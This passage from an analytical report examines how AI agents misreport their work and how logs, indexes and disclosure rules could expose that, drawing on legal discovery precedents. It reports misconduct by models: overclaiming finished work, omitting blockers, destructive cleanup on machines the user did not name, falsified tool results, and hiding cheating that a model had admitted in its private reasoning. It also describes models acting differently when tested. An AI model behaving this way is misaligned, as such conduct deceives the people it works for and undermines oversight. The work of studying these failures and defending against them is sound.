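Agents could also satisfy the rule by doubting everything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* points out that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims favors leaving things out. The researchers propose comparing three reports on the same work. For the contract review, these could be:

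- **Overstated:** "The contract review is complete."
- **Accurate:** "The agent read 78 of the 90 contracts and did not open the other 12."
- **Too cautious:** "The agent cannot confirm that it has reviewed the contracts."

A test that checks only for false claims might pass the last version, although it contains no information for the buyer about the 78 contracts the agent did read. The accurate version should score above both of the others.

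None of this requires a finding of intent. The OverclaimBench paper suggests that training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, without checking whether the work was complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think an agent may well have believed its tests had passed. Intent may matter to a developer choosing how to correct a model, but a buyer can reject the report without establishing it.

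### The closing message of the acquisition example

Applying the list to the acquisition example takes a few more invented details. The buyer told the agent to read every contract and not to change any shared files. The agent overwrote the spreadsheet while saving its forecast, and the file history keeps the earlier version for 30 days. The agent did not test its forecasting method on past years. The closing message could then read:

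> Revenue was $40 million last year, according to the audited accounts. The agent forecasts $46 million for next year, but $9 million of that depends on a contract that may end in March. Without the contract, the forecast is $37 million. The agent has not confirmed whether the customer will renew, and has not tested its forecasting method on earlier years. It read in full 78 of the 90 contracts you asked it to read, and found no unusual terms in them. It did not open the other 12, listed on page 3, which could contain terms that affect the price. While saving its forecast, the agent overwrote the shared sales spreadsheet, although you had asked it not to change any shared files. The file history keeps the earlier version for 30 days, so the spreadsheet's owner needs to decide by then whether to restore it. The agent took no other action that is hard to undo.

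This takes about 160 words, leaving almost half of the 300-word message for other findings. Each gap appears beside the result it affects. The spreadsheet has its own paragraph because it affects neither the forecast nor the contract review.

A checker can compare most of the statements about the agent's conduct with the log. The statement that the agent "found no unusual terms" is the hardest to check, because the log can show that the text of all 78 contracts reached the agent, but not that the agent noticed everything important in it. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about 17% of the planted defects even when they had seen all the relevant lines. Some agents that approved a faulty proof had restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though they had read the argument they expected. An agent could make the same mistake with a contract that looks standard except for one changed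 clause, so the buyer's lawyer should still read a sample of the 78.

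## What OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have already written rules that cover much of what belongs in such a closing message. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, does the same for its Claude models. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, so the rules can affect every report the models write, even when no court or customer gets involved.

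OpenAI has updated the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* at least twice. The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

### Which facts a model must volunteer

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The standard for withholding is close to the "total mix" test in *TSC*. The March date would count as material under both, because learning it changes how a buyer understands the forecast.

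OpenAI also wants models to be open about their actions, especially those that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. When a model cannot follow an instruction, it should "be explicit about this". In September 2025, OpenAI added to its Model Spec that agents should minimize irreversible actions and disclose them. It compares an agent to a consultant working within a scope the client has agreed to. These rules would require the acquisition agent to report the overwritten spreadsheet.

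Anthropic's constitution comes closer to describing burying. Under it, Claude should basically never create false impressions, including through "technically true statements or selective framings". Claude should also share relevant information by default, although considerations such as danger to third parties or a business's legitimate reasons for privacy can outweigh this. Anthropic's standards for good professional work include honesty about what Claude did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made.

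Both companies ask their models to disclose more than securities law requires, since that law often allows silence. Their rules are more like a human agent's duty to keep the principal informed.

The companies' rules on omissions are narrower in one respect than the duty in *Hustad v. Drives*, where a human agent could be liable for neglect. OpenAI's rule covers information that a model withholds "deliberately", and Anthropic's covers false impressions that Claude creates intentionally. An agent that put the March date on page 40 because it failed to see the connection with the forecast would break neither rule. The companies' rules on reporting a model's own work are not limited to deliberate omissions, so they would apply even if an agent failed to mention the 12 unopened contracts by mistake.

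### Where the facts must go

Neither document has anything like the SEC's rule that the main risks go near the front, or the FTC staff's advice to put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies. An agent could state the forecast on page 3 and the March date on page 40 without breaking an explicit rule in either document. Anthropic's ban on selective framings might cover this, but only if someone judged that the arrangement deliberately misled the reader.

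Under the Model Spec, models should be thorough but avoid redundant text, which wastes the user's time and the developer's money. This is only a guideline, so the context of a conversation can override it without anyone saying so. The Model Spec has no equivalent of the SEC's 15-page threshold for a summary.

OpenAI has addressed where information appears in an answer mostly through product updates. In February 2026, it reported that a new version of GPT-5.2 Instant was better at "placing the most important info upfront". An update in March reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and another in May made overly long answers less common. The release notes do not explain how the model distinguishes text whose removal would help a reader, such as "forecasts are always uncertain", from text whose removal would harm one, such as the March date.

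OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions that the company advised earlier models to show their work on hard calculations before giving the answer. That may have made the answer more accurate, but it also made it less prominent by putting it last. OpenAI now relies on training for such problems, and its August update removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering.

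Anthropic addresses a different problem: whether people can check the work at all. Its constitution tells Claude that, because it works quickly and with great skill, it may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. This resembles a duty to organize the documents one produces, but it does not specify an order, an index or labels, so an agent could reasonably conclude that a 60-page report and a complete log were enough.

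### Who can switch the rules off

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's changeable rules, the instructions of the developer (the business that builds a product on the model), the user's instructions, and finally the guidelines. Truthfulness is a default at the user's level. The user or the developer can override it with an explicit instruction, but not through hints in the context.

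This matters when the buyer gets an agent that a supplier has built on an OpenAI model, because the supplier is then the developer. It could instruct the model to leave notes about method out of its reports, and the buyer would never see that instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such messages and that users' goals may differ from the developer's. A human agent's duty to inform can be limited only if the principal agrees, but here the supplier could limit what the agent reports without telling the buyer.

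Anthropic does not let a business that builds on Claude switch off Claude's basic honesty toward users, but the business can restrict what Claude volunteers. This could be a problem in the case of Riedl and Desai's shopping agent, because the company that had a deal with the more expensive seller would presumably call its reasons for the restriction legitimate.

A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to hand over any instructions that limit what the agent reports.

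### How OpenAI measures compliance

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well its models follow the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 specific requirements. In one, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the model must still write just one when a user asks for three.

OpenAI's model GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, given the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what counts as compliance. It grades each answer five times, and the middle score is used. A 6 or 7 is a pass.

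| Model | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from 72% to the high 80s is too large to be chance, although part of it reflects changes OpenAI made to the Model Spec after it had trained the older models. The difference between 89% and 87% may be due to chance, since a score of 87% would have a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points either way if the 596 conversations were a random sample. The grader is also the model with the highest score, so it may have given higher scores to answers like its own. The researchers compared the grading notes with human judgments and reviewed the disagreements.

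The test's main weakness for studying buried facts is that so little of it concerns them. It has 596 conversations for 225 requirements, an average of two or three each. A model that failed all three conversations about omission would lose only half a percentage point from its total. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight the requirements by importance.

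The published test also excludes agents, which OpenAI evaluates internally with other tests. The buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from a score of 87% about whether an agent that has taken 1,400 actions will disclose that it left 12 contracts unopened.

### Obstacles missing from GPT-6.2's reports

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the models, has a separate section on "Blocker Deception".

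OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models could usually recognize and report an obstacle, but didn't do so reliably unless told to. The protection also depends on the product, so a supplier that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own software would presumably have to write similar instructions.

The same release made the models' writing shorter. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that Astra is more concise by default and that OpenAI suggests customers revisit old prompts that tell the model to "be concise". No published evidence shows that brevity caused the omissions, and reporting a missing file takes only one sentence. But a customer who keeps the old instruction is asking an already brief model to cut more. A safer instruction would be "Be concise, but always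 list the files you could not open."

The tests may also understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, customers will see more omissions than OpenAI did. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time, and so treats an unchanged score as a decline.

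ChatGPT was already making false claims about finished work in 2025, when OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba gave the example of asking it to build a website and getting the false reply "Yes, I did a great job" (Dataconomy, 2025). Forkast describes two incidents from the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in July 2026. The model ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines that the user had not named, and it edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not been.

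Forkast also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating out of its summaries for users while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. Such an omission meets the "deliberately" condition in OpenAI's rule, because the reasoning shows that the model had identified the fact it left out. Users normally see at most a summary of that reasoning, so only the company could routinely compare the reasoning with what users were told.

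In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6.2 models then got worse at mentioning obstacles. A customer therefore cannot assume that a newer model reports its failures more reliably, even when it is better in most other ways.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the same kind of fault. The model occasionally falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected. This fault is narrower than the one OverclaimBench measures, because a model could report every tool result accurately and still falsely imply that it had read all the files.

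### How training can reward hiding a gap

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a person or another AI system grades the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a grader prefers reports that look complete, a model can learn to write them.

In a hypothetical example, a grader gives 10 points to a report that appears complete and 6 to one that admits a gap. A report gets 0 if the grader discovers that it falsely claims to be complete. If the chance of discovery is *p*, a false claim earns 10(1 − *p*) points on average. Training therefore favors the false claim whenever *p* is below 40%, because it earns more than the 6 points for admitting the gap.

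The developer could raise the score for an admission to 8, which would lower the break-even point to 20%. Leaving the admission at 6 and deducting 10 points for a false claim that the grader discovers would have the same effect. But if the grader penalizes only false statements, a report that omits the gap gets the full 10 points every time, so the penalty must also cover material omissions.

Raising the score for an admission to 10 would create another problem, because an agent could open one contract, admit to skipping the other 89, and get full marks.

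Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the new model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but OpenAI accepts the general danger. In explaining why its models fall short of the Model Spec, it notes that a model can produce the right output in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

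### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI tried to change these incentives after o3, a reasoning model from April 2025 that often claimed to have done things it had not. While training GPT-5 Thinking, the company gave the model partly or completely impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting it could not do them.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of o3's responses in a sample of typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In another test, researchers removed the pictures from questions about charts. o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

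An impossible task is useful for training because the developer knows in advance that the right answer is to admit it could not be done, so a model cannot earn the reward by being lazy. But models also commonly fail by skipping work they could have done, and training them to report "I could not" may not teach them to report "I did not". The acquisition agent could have opened the 12 contracts but did not. The agents in OverclaimBench could also have opened every file, so they needed to report that they had not.

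To train for this second kind of admission, a developer could give the agent a feasible task, use the log to count what the agent skipped, and grade its report against that count. The developer would score the quality of the work separately. An agent that read 78 contracts and reported 78 would score well for honesty but less well for thoroughness, and could not improve either score by claiming 90.

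In research published in December 2025, OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a second message, called a confession, listing the instructions it had and had not followed. The grader scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the main answer's score. Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

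A confession would help an overseer who reads it, but it could also become another place to bury facts. If the buyer gets only the closing message and nobody forwards the confession, even an honest confession is no more useful to the buyer than a line in the log. The model would have to include the material parts in the report itself.

### Who can be held to a duty

A court can order a company to pay, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada, or to stop publishing a claim, as the Munich court did with Google. It cannot usefully penalize a model, which has no money to lose, so someone has to correct the model by training it, changing its instructions or redesigning the product that uses it.

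The developer can do this quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of the model's answers. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, waited more than a year for a ruling on the chatbot's bad advice.

But correcting a model doesn't help people the old version has already harmed. If the buyer overpaid because the March date was on page 40, improving the model next month won't recover the money.

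It would also be hard to sue OpenAI just for breaking its own rules. The company says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models currently do. A customer who complained that a model had hidden an obstacle would have trouble showing that OpenAI had promised the model would disclose it.

Passages about the company's own conduct are easier to enforce. OpenAI, for example, commits not to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. If it did so, the FTC could treat the public commitment as a deceptive claim about a product.

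A duty on the company can also cover things the model does not control. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, ChatGPT drops parts of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know this has happened. If the buyer mentioned the March date in a dropped part, the model cannot repeat it and may have no indication that anything is missing. A rule about the model's honesty would not solve this, but the company could make the software display a notice.

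### Company rules and outside duties

Speed is not the only argument for leaving disclosure to developers. OpenAI argues that "helpful and safe" means different things in different contexts, and that people writing rules cannot foresee every case. A pirate story, a medical question and a 60-page report need different amounts of qualification. A statute that tried to cover all of them would probably lead to more boilerplate warnings. A developer can also test a change on thousands of tasks before releasing it, which a court cannot do with a ruling.

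OpenAI's process is more open than most companies' internal policies because anyone can read the Model Spec. OpenAI argues that publishing it helps people tell whether a model's odd behavior is a mistake or a choice. But OpenAI also writes the rule, trains the model, designs the test, supplies the grader and decides what to publish. Its commercial interest in short, confident answers can conflict with the rule at each step.

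The published results are sometimes hard to check. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card gave "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model makes things up, and omitted the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a 5% error rate means 1 error in 20 answers, which would be nearly worthless as evidence, or 500 in 10,000.

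OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety organization. OpenAI's own part of the card lists two tests, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", under the heading "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users".

The argument that disclosure depends on context is strongest for tone, length and the choice among many minor caveats, and developers should keep control of those. It is weak for facts that can be checked in an agent's log, such as whether the agent opened all 90 contracts, changed a shared file or met an error it could not get past. These facts do not depend on anyone's values. A contract or regulation could require the supplier to report them, and make it liable when the report does not match the log.

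Such a duty would still not catch the omission of the March date, because nobody can tell from a log that a date in one contract matters to a forecast. For facts like that, an outside rule could require developers to publish how often their models leave material facts out of long reports, along with the number of test items and examples of the failures. Customers could then compare models' omission rates before choosing one to assess a company.

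## Agent action logs and the US rule on organizing produced documents

Nobody can enforce a duty to report what the log shows unless they can find the relevant entries. The acquisition agent's log has 1,400 entries, and final reports mention on average less than a tenth of the actions behind them. American courts faced the same difficulty long before AI, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, and a party with something to hide can bury it among a large number of other documents.

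Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these demands. In 1980, the committee that drafts the rules added a sentence on how documents must arrive, because parties were deliberately mixing critical documents with others. According to the committee's notes, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Rule 34*, this was "apparently not rare". The sentence, now Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(i), is a production-organization duty with two options. A party must produce its documents either:

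- as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or
- organized and labeled to match the categories in the request.

The party producing the documents chooses between the two. Under the next clause, (E)(ii), it must produce electronic files in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them or in a "reasonably usable" form, unless the request names a form.

### A hard drive with 202 unlabeled folders

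In *Pass & Seymour v. Hubbell*, an infringement suit over 15 patents on electrical safety devices, Hubbell made 72 requests for documents. Pass & Seymour delivered the equivalent of 405,367 pages on a hard drive, in 202 unlabeled folders with no index. The company argued that it had produced the documents as it kept them in the usual course of business, but its only evidence was its attorney's statement.

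Magistrate Judge David Peebles found that insufficient. Peebles (2008), in *Pass & Seymour, Inc. v. Hubbell Inc*, held that a party choosing the first option must prove that it keeps its documents in that order and must explain the order to the other side. He gave the company 30 days to supply an index showing who had kept each document, where, and under what filing system. But he refused to make it match the documents to the 72 requests, which would have been "unfair and unduly onerous" with so many pages.

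The first option therefore works only when the existing order helps an outsider find records. Peebles added in a footnote that a company whose filing system hides relevant records may break the rule even if it hands them over exactly as it keeps them.

### The argument that search is enough

The best-known argument for requiring less comes from a dispute about gas wells. WPX Energy had scanned about 20,000 pages into searchable PDF files, as the plaintiffs had asked, and the plaintiffs then wanted to know which pages answered which request. Judge James Browning first ordered WPX to tell them, then changed course. Browning (2014), in *Anderson Living Trust v. WPX Energy Production, LLC*, gave two main reasons:

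- Since 2006, Rule 34 has listed "electronically stored information" alongside "documents", and the organizing clause mentions only documents.
- People who receive searchable files can filter, group and order them in their own way and at their own expense.

Browning admitted that the "vast majority of courts" disagreed, and that electronic files can become useless when somebody tips them out of their folders.

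Most courts still apply the organizing clause to electronic files. *Document Correlation Under Fed.R.Civ.P. 34(b)(2)(E)* (Berman, 2025) describes an Illinois ruling from July 2025 that did so, although another judge in the same federal district has relied on Browning's searchability argument, according to the law firm Sidley. In August 2025, a Vermont judge ruled against the University of Vermont, which had produced searchable PDFs with data about each file. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2025) reports that the university called matching files to requests "busy-work". The judge agreed that the university did not have to match them, but ruled that it then had to deliver the files organized as they were on its own systems, which it had not done.

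The rule's history also counts against Browning. In 2006, the committee had first proposed "an electronically searchable form" as a default for electronic files. It switched to "reasonably usable" partly because barely searchable files could have met the first standard.

A keyword search of an agent's log can give a misleading match or miss an event. In the acquisition example, a search for the name of one of the 12 contracts the agent never opened still returns a match, because the agent listed all 90 names in the contracts folder when it started. A search for "overwrite" may find nothing, because the software probably recorded the change to the spreadsheet as an ordinary "write". To search well, the overseer has to know what happened and how the software recorded it.

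Berman, who thinks matching thousands of files to requests costs too much, argues more convincingly that recipients can sort the files and recover their original order if each file comes with standard details such as its owner, folder and date. This also works for logs if the entries have the right details. If one field names the file and another records whether the agent listed, read or changed it, the overseer can find the spreadsheet by sorting.

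### Answering a question with "see the log"

Parties in a lawsuit can also send each other written questions. Rule 33(d) lets a party answer by pointing to its business records, but only if finding the answer would take both sides about the same effort. Crushendo's *FRCP 33* sets out that the party must also specify the records in enough detail for the other side to find them as readily as the answering party could. Under the committee's notes, in the U.S. Code (2011), a party may not answer with a mass of records that only someone familiar with them could use.

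Berman's *When Can a Party Refer to Produced Records as an Answer* describes a contract dispute in which a Florida court applied this rule in January 2025. The defendants had answered every disputed question by citing the same 351 pages of invoices and 52 pages of text messages. Illegible handwriting and sticky notes covered some of the invoices. The court found it hard to believe that the same pages fully answered every question. It also held that finding the answers would take the other side more effort than it would take the defendants, partly because only the defendants could decipher the notes and messages.

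Suppose the overseer asks the acquisition agent which files it changed, and the agent just attaches its log. At 15 seconds per entry, the overseer would need almost six hours to read the log, while the agent would need a few minutes at most. The agent could acceptably answer by pointing to the relevant entry, as in "See entry 1,163."

Courts generally accept records as answers to questions about objective facts, but not to questions about what a party contends. Similarly, a log can show that the agent read a contract, but not why the agent considered the terms normal.

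According to the committee's notes, a party that already has a summary of its records should hand that over too. If the agent made a table of contract end dates while preparing its forecast, the buyer should get the table. The buyer could then find the March date in one line instead of searching 78 contracts.

### Why time order is not enough

A raw log resembles the first option in Rule 34, since the supplier would hand over the entries as the software stored them. In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Collins & Aikman Corp* (2009), Judge Shira Scheindlin explained that this option rests on the assumption that people who do routine, repetitive work have a reason to keep their records in order, so their filing system should also help an outsider.

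The SEC had given a defendant in a fraud case 1.7 million documents, spread over 36 databases, in response to 54 requests. Scheindlin held that an investigation is not routine work, so the SEC could not use the first option and had to organize the documents by request. The SEC's lawyers had already sorted many of them into about 175 folders. She thought it plainly unfair to make the defendant search ten million pages for documents the SEC had already identified.

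Assessing a company is more like an investigation than keeping a payroll. Neither the supplier nor the buyer files anything in the order of an agent's tool calls (its requests, such as to read a file or run a program), although the supplier could correctly reply that the logging itself is routine. The agent may open a contract, run a calculation, hit an error and list a folder before it returns to the contract. These steps are next to each other in the log only because they happened one after another.

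The raw log is a poor place to start, but it should remain available. An engineer needs its time order to trace a fault, and an overseer needs it to see whether the agent had read the March clause before it made the forecast.

The second option requires labels that match the categories in a request, but when an agent finishes its work, nobody has requested anything yet. The buyer could solve this by writing the questions before the work starts. Default questions could cover the four facts that a final report should state first: skipped work, departures from instructions, actions that are hard to undo, and unverified outcomes.

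The buyer will also think of new questions later, and software can re-sort the same 1,400 log entries for them in seconds, which nobody could do with 80 boxes of paper. Peebles refused to order matching because of the burden, but that burden almost disappears with a log.

Rule 34 may also apply to logs directly. Recent decisions allow parties to demand relevant AI prompts, outputs and activity logs, according to the National Law Review's *Litigation Minute* (2026). A company might object that it has no index and the rule does not require it to create one. In September 2025, a Texas judge rejected a similar objection from a construction company that did not want to produce its project dashboards. Sidley reports that the judge distinguished creating a new document from querying an existing database.

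### An index for the acquisition log

An index for the acquisition example could have two pages. The first would answer questions the buyer set in advance. The entry numbers are invented.

| Question | Answer | Log entries |
|---|---|---|
| Which contracts did the agent not open? | 12 of 90, listed by name | None (entry 2 lists all 90 files) |
| Which contracts did it read only in part? | None of the 78 it opened | 212 entries, from entry 14 |
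| Which shared files did it change? | 1, the sales spreadsheet | 1,163 |
| Which actions failed and never succeeded later? | 3 web pages that did not load | 655, 656 and 1,021 |
| Which contract matters most to the forecast? | One worth $9 million of the $46 million, which may end in March | 233 (the clause) and 1,158 (the calculation) |

The second page puts every entry in exactly one category. Each count would link to the full list of entries behind it.

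| Category | Entries | First entry |
|---|---|---|
| Listing or searching files | 301 | 2 |
| Reading contracts | 212 | 14 |
| Reading the company's other files | 388 | 5 |
| Running calculations | 264 | 57 |
| Creating or changing the agent's own working files | 187 | 61 |
| Changing shared files | 1 | 1,163 |
| Looking up web pages | 29 | 640 |
| Unclassified | 18 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,400** | |

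The counts must add up to 1,400, so somebody would notice if an awkward entry were missing from the index. Without the unclassified row, the software would have to put 18 entries into categories where they might not belong, and an overseer would not know to look at them.

The overwritten spreadsheet is easy to spot because it has its own row in the index. If the index had a single category for creating or changing files, that category's row would show 188 entries, and the overwriting would be buried again under an accurate label. Whoever chooses the categories can therefore hide a fact without falsifying anything, so the buyer should specify the categories that matter before the work begins.

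The 12 unopened contracts left no log entries, so they could not appear on the second page. A reader can find them only if the index also includes a list of what the agent should have opened, which here is the 90 names in the folder.

### What the EU's AI Act and OpenTelemetry cover

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including those that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates (Article 12). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19), and so must organizations that use the systems (Article 26).

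None of these articles requires an index, though Article 12 comes close for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognizing faces at a distance. Logs from these systems must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The legislature has in effect requested these items in advance, and the second option in Rule 34 depends on such a request.

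The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The acquisition agent would probably fall outside the duties even then, because assessing a company for a buyer is not on the list.

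Keeping a log for six months also does little good if nobody reads it in time. The file history keeps the old version of the spreadsheet for only 30 days, so an overseer who first opened the log in the fifth month would learn of the damage too late to undo it.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common labels for the data that software records about itself. Its conventions for AI agents include labels for the kind of operation (calling a model, running a tool or starting another agent), the name of the tool, and the type of any error. When suppliers use the same labels, a buyer can index all their logs with one program.

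These labels describe steps in the software and give little information about the task. "Ran the file-writing tool" could refer to writing the shared spreadsheet or the agent's own notes. The file name is usually in the details the agent gives the tool, but OpenTelemetry makes recording those details optional because they may contain private data. A buyer who wants to find the spreadsheet needs to require the supplier to record them.

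### Tools that tie claims to log entries

An index by category tells an overseer what the agent did, but a reader of the final report often starts from the other end, with a claim, and wants to see what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool for this. It works in three steps:

1. Ordinary software copies the session and splits it into records, such as messages, tool calls and results. It also notes any part of the transcript that it does not recognize.
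2. An AI model groups related records. For example, several file reads might form a phase called "inspect".
3. The model adds labeled links. One type shows that an action produced a file, another that a test checked a change, and another that a result supports a claim.

A reviewer can start at a claim in the final answer, follow the links back to a table or test, and open the original record.

Kim and colleagues tried the tool on two sessions of OpenAI's Codex. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library, and reported a single passing test run in its final status. The linked record showed two runs, the first of which tested the main behavior. The agent then noticed that it had not handled missing data properly, fixed this, and ran the second test. Unlike the final status, the record let a reviewer see which test covered which behavior.

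Two sessions can show that the tool works, but not how often its links are right. Kim and colleagues did not measure the links' accuracy or whether the tool helps people find more errors. They warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and suggest processing the same session several times to see whether the model produces the same links.

*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) measured how well an AI model, not a person, could judge whether agents had followed a policy. The model read either a condensed record of the agents' actions or that record together with the full log. Scores are on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

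| Set of tasks | Condensed record alone | Full log first, then the record | Record first, then the full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.777 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| τ-bench | 0.920 | 0.854 | 0.789 |

On both sets, adding the full log made the scores worse, although the gap between 0.777 and 0.740 could be chance. It also made the SHADE-Arena material about 15 times as long. On a third set, CUA, adding the log to the condensed record improved the score by 0.108, so condensing can also remove something the reader needs. This is a good reason to link an index to individual log entries instead of attaching the whole log, so that the reader can open the details that matter without reading everything.

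The AI reader also did better when the condensed record came last, after the log. People pay most attention to the start of a text, so an index for people should still come first.

### Which labels software can assign without the model

An index's reliability depends on who writes it. If the acquisition agent indexed its own work, it could list entry 1,163 under "saved the forecast", which would be accurate but give the overseer no reason to open the entry. Having a second model write the index would keep any motive the agent had to protect itself from affecting the labels, but the second model could choose the same uninformative label.

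The best protection is to let ordinary software assign as many labels as it can. Labels differ in how much judgment they need:

- **Software alone** can record the time, the tool, the file, whether the agent read or changed it, how much text came back, and any error.
- **Software with a rule from a person** can mark a file as shared or a command as hard to undo, once somebody has listed the shared folders and the dangerous commands. It can also count the unopened contracts, once somebody has told it which 90 files are the contracts.
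- **A model or a person** has to decide whether a clause is unusual, which entry supports a claim, and why the agent did something.

In the acquisition index, software could fill in the first four answers on the first page and everything on the second. Only the last answer, about the forecast, needs a model to connect a clause in a contract with a number in a calculation. Software could help with that answer too if it tracked which tables and columns each result comes from, as Kim and colleagues suggest. It could then list the contracts behind the $46 million in order of size, and the model would only have to check when the largest ones end.

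Software labels can also mislead. If an agent reads or changes a file from inside a program it has written, the log may show only that it ran a program. To catch this, the supplier has to record which files change on the computer itself, as well as which tools the agent calls. The label "opened" doesn't show how much of a file reached the agent, so the software should record that too.

The agent must also be unable to edit the log. *Assay* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written code, signs each record with a secret key. In a supervised setup, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls holds the key, and the agent never sees it. *Soei* (2026) describes a log in which each record contains a code calculated from its contents and the record before it, so changing one record invalidates every later code. Its prototype checked about 126,000 records a second, so checking 1,400 would take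 about a hundredth of a second.

Neither method makes a label correct. If the software files the spreadsheet under the wrong category, a signature proves only that nobody has changed the mistake since. Signatures also do not stop the supplier, who controls the software, from leaving something out. Peebles would not accept an attorney's word that documents were in their usual order, and a buyer has equally little reason to accept a supplier's word that a log is complete. The buyer can test the log by giving the agent a small task with known steps and checking that each step appears.

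The labels that do need a model should look different from the rest, so that an overseer knows which ones to doubt. *Soei* gives every link it infers a confidence level and lists the numbers of the entries the link is based on, so an overseer can check a sample. Suppose the acquisition report has 40 such links and 4 are wrong. An overseer who checks 10 at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one error, which would be a good reason to check the other 30.

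## What human reviewers catch, and whether AI readers can replace them

An index leads an overseer to the right log entry, but the overseer still has to notice what is wrong there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program whose agent operates a web browser. The program shows the user a trace with the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The agent writes much of this itself, so a trace can be wrong in ways that a log made by ordinary software cannot.

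### Errors that step summaries hid

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

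In another task, a participant used an agent to add side dishes to a pizza order. The trace listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Summaries shortened it but could hide a mistake inside a step. For example, "Calculated the cost of daily tickets" would be a fair summary of a calculation that used an invented price.

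The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was right.

| Design | What it showed | Accuracy when the answer was wrong | Accuracy when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
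| Specification | A checklist of what the task required, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

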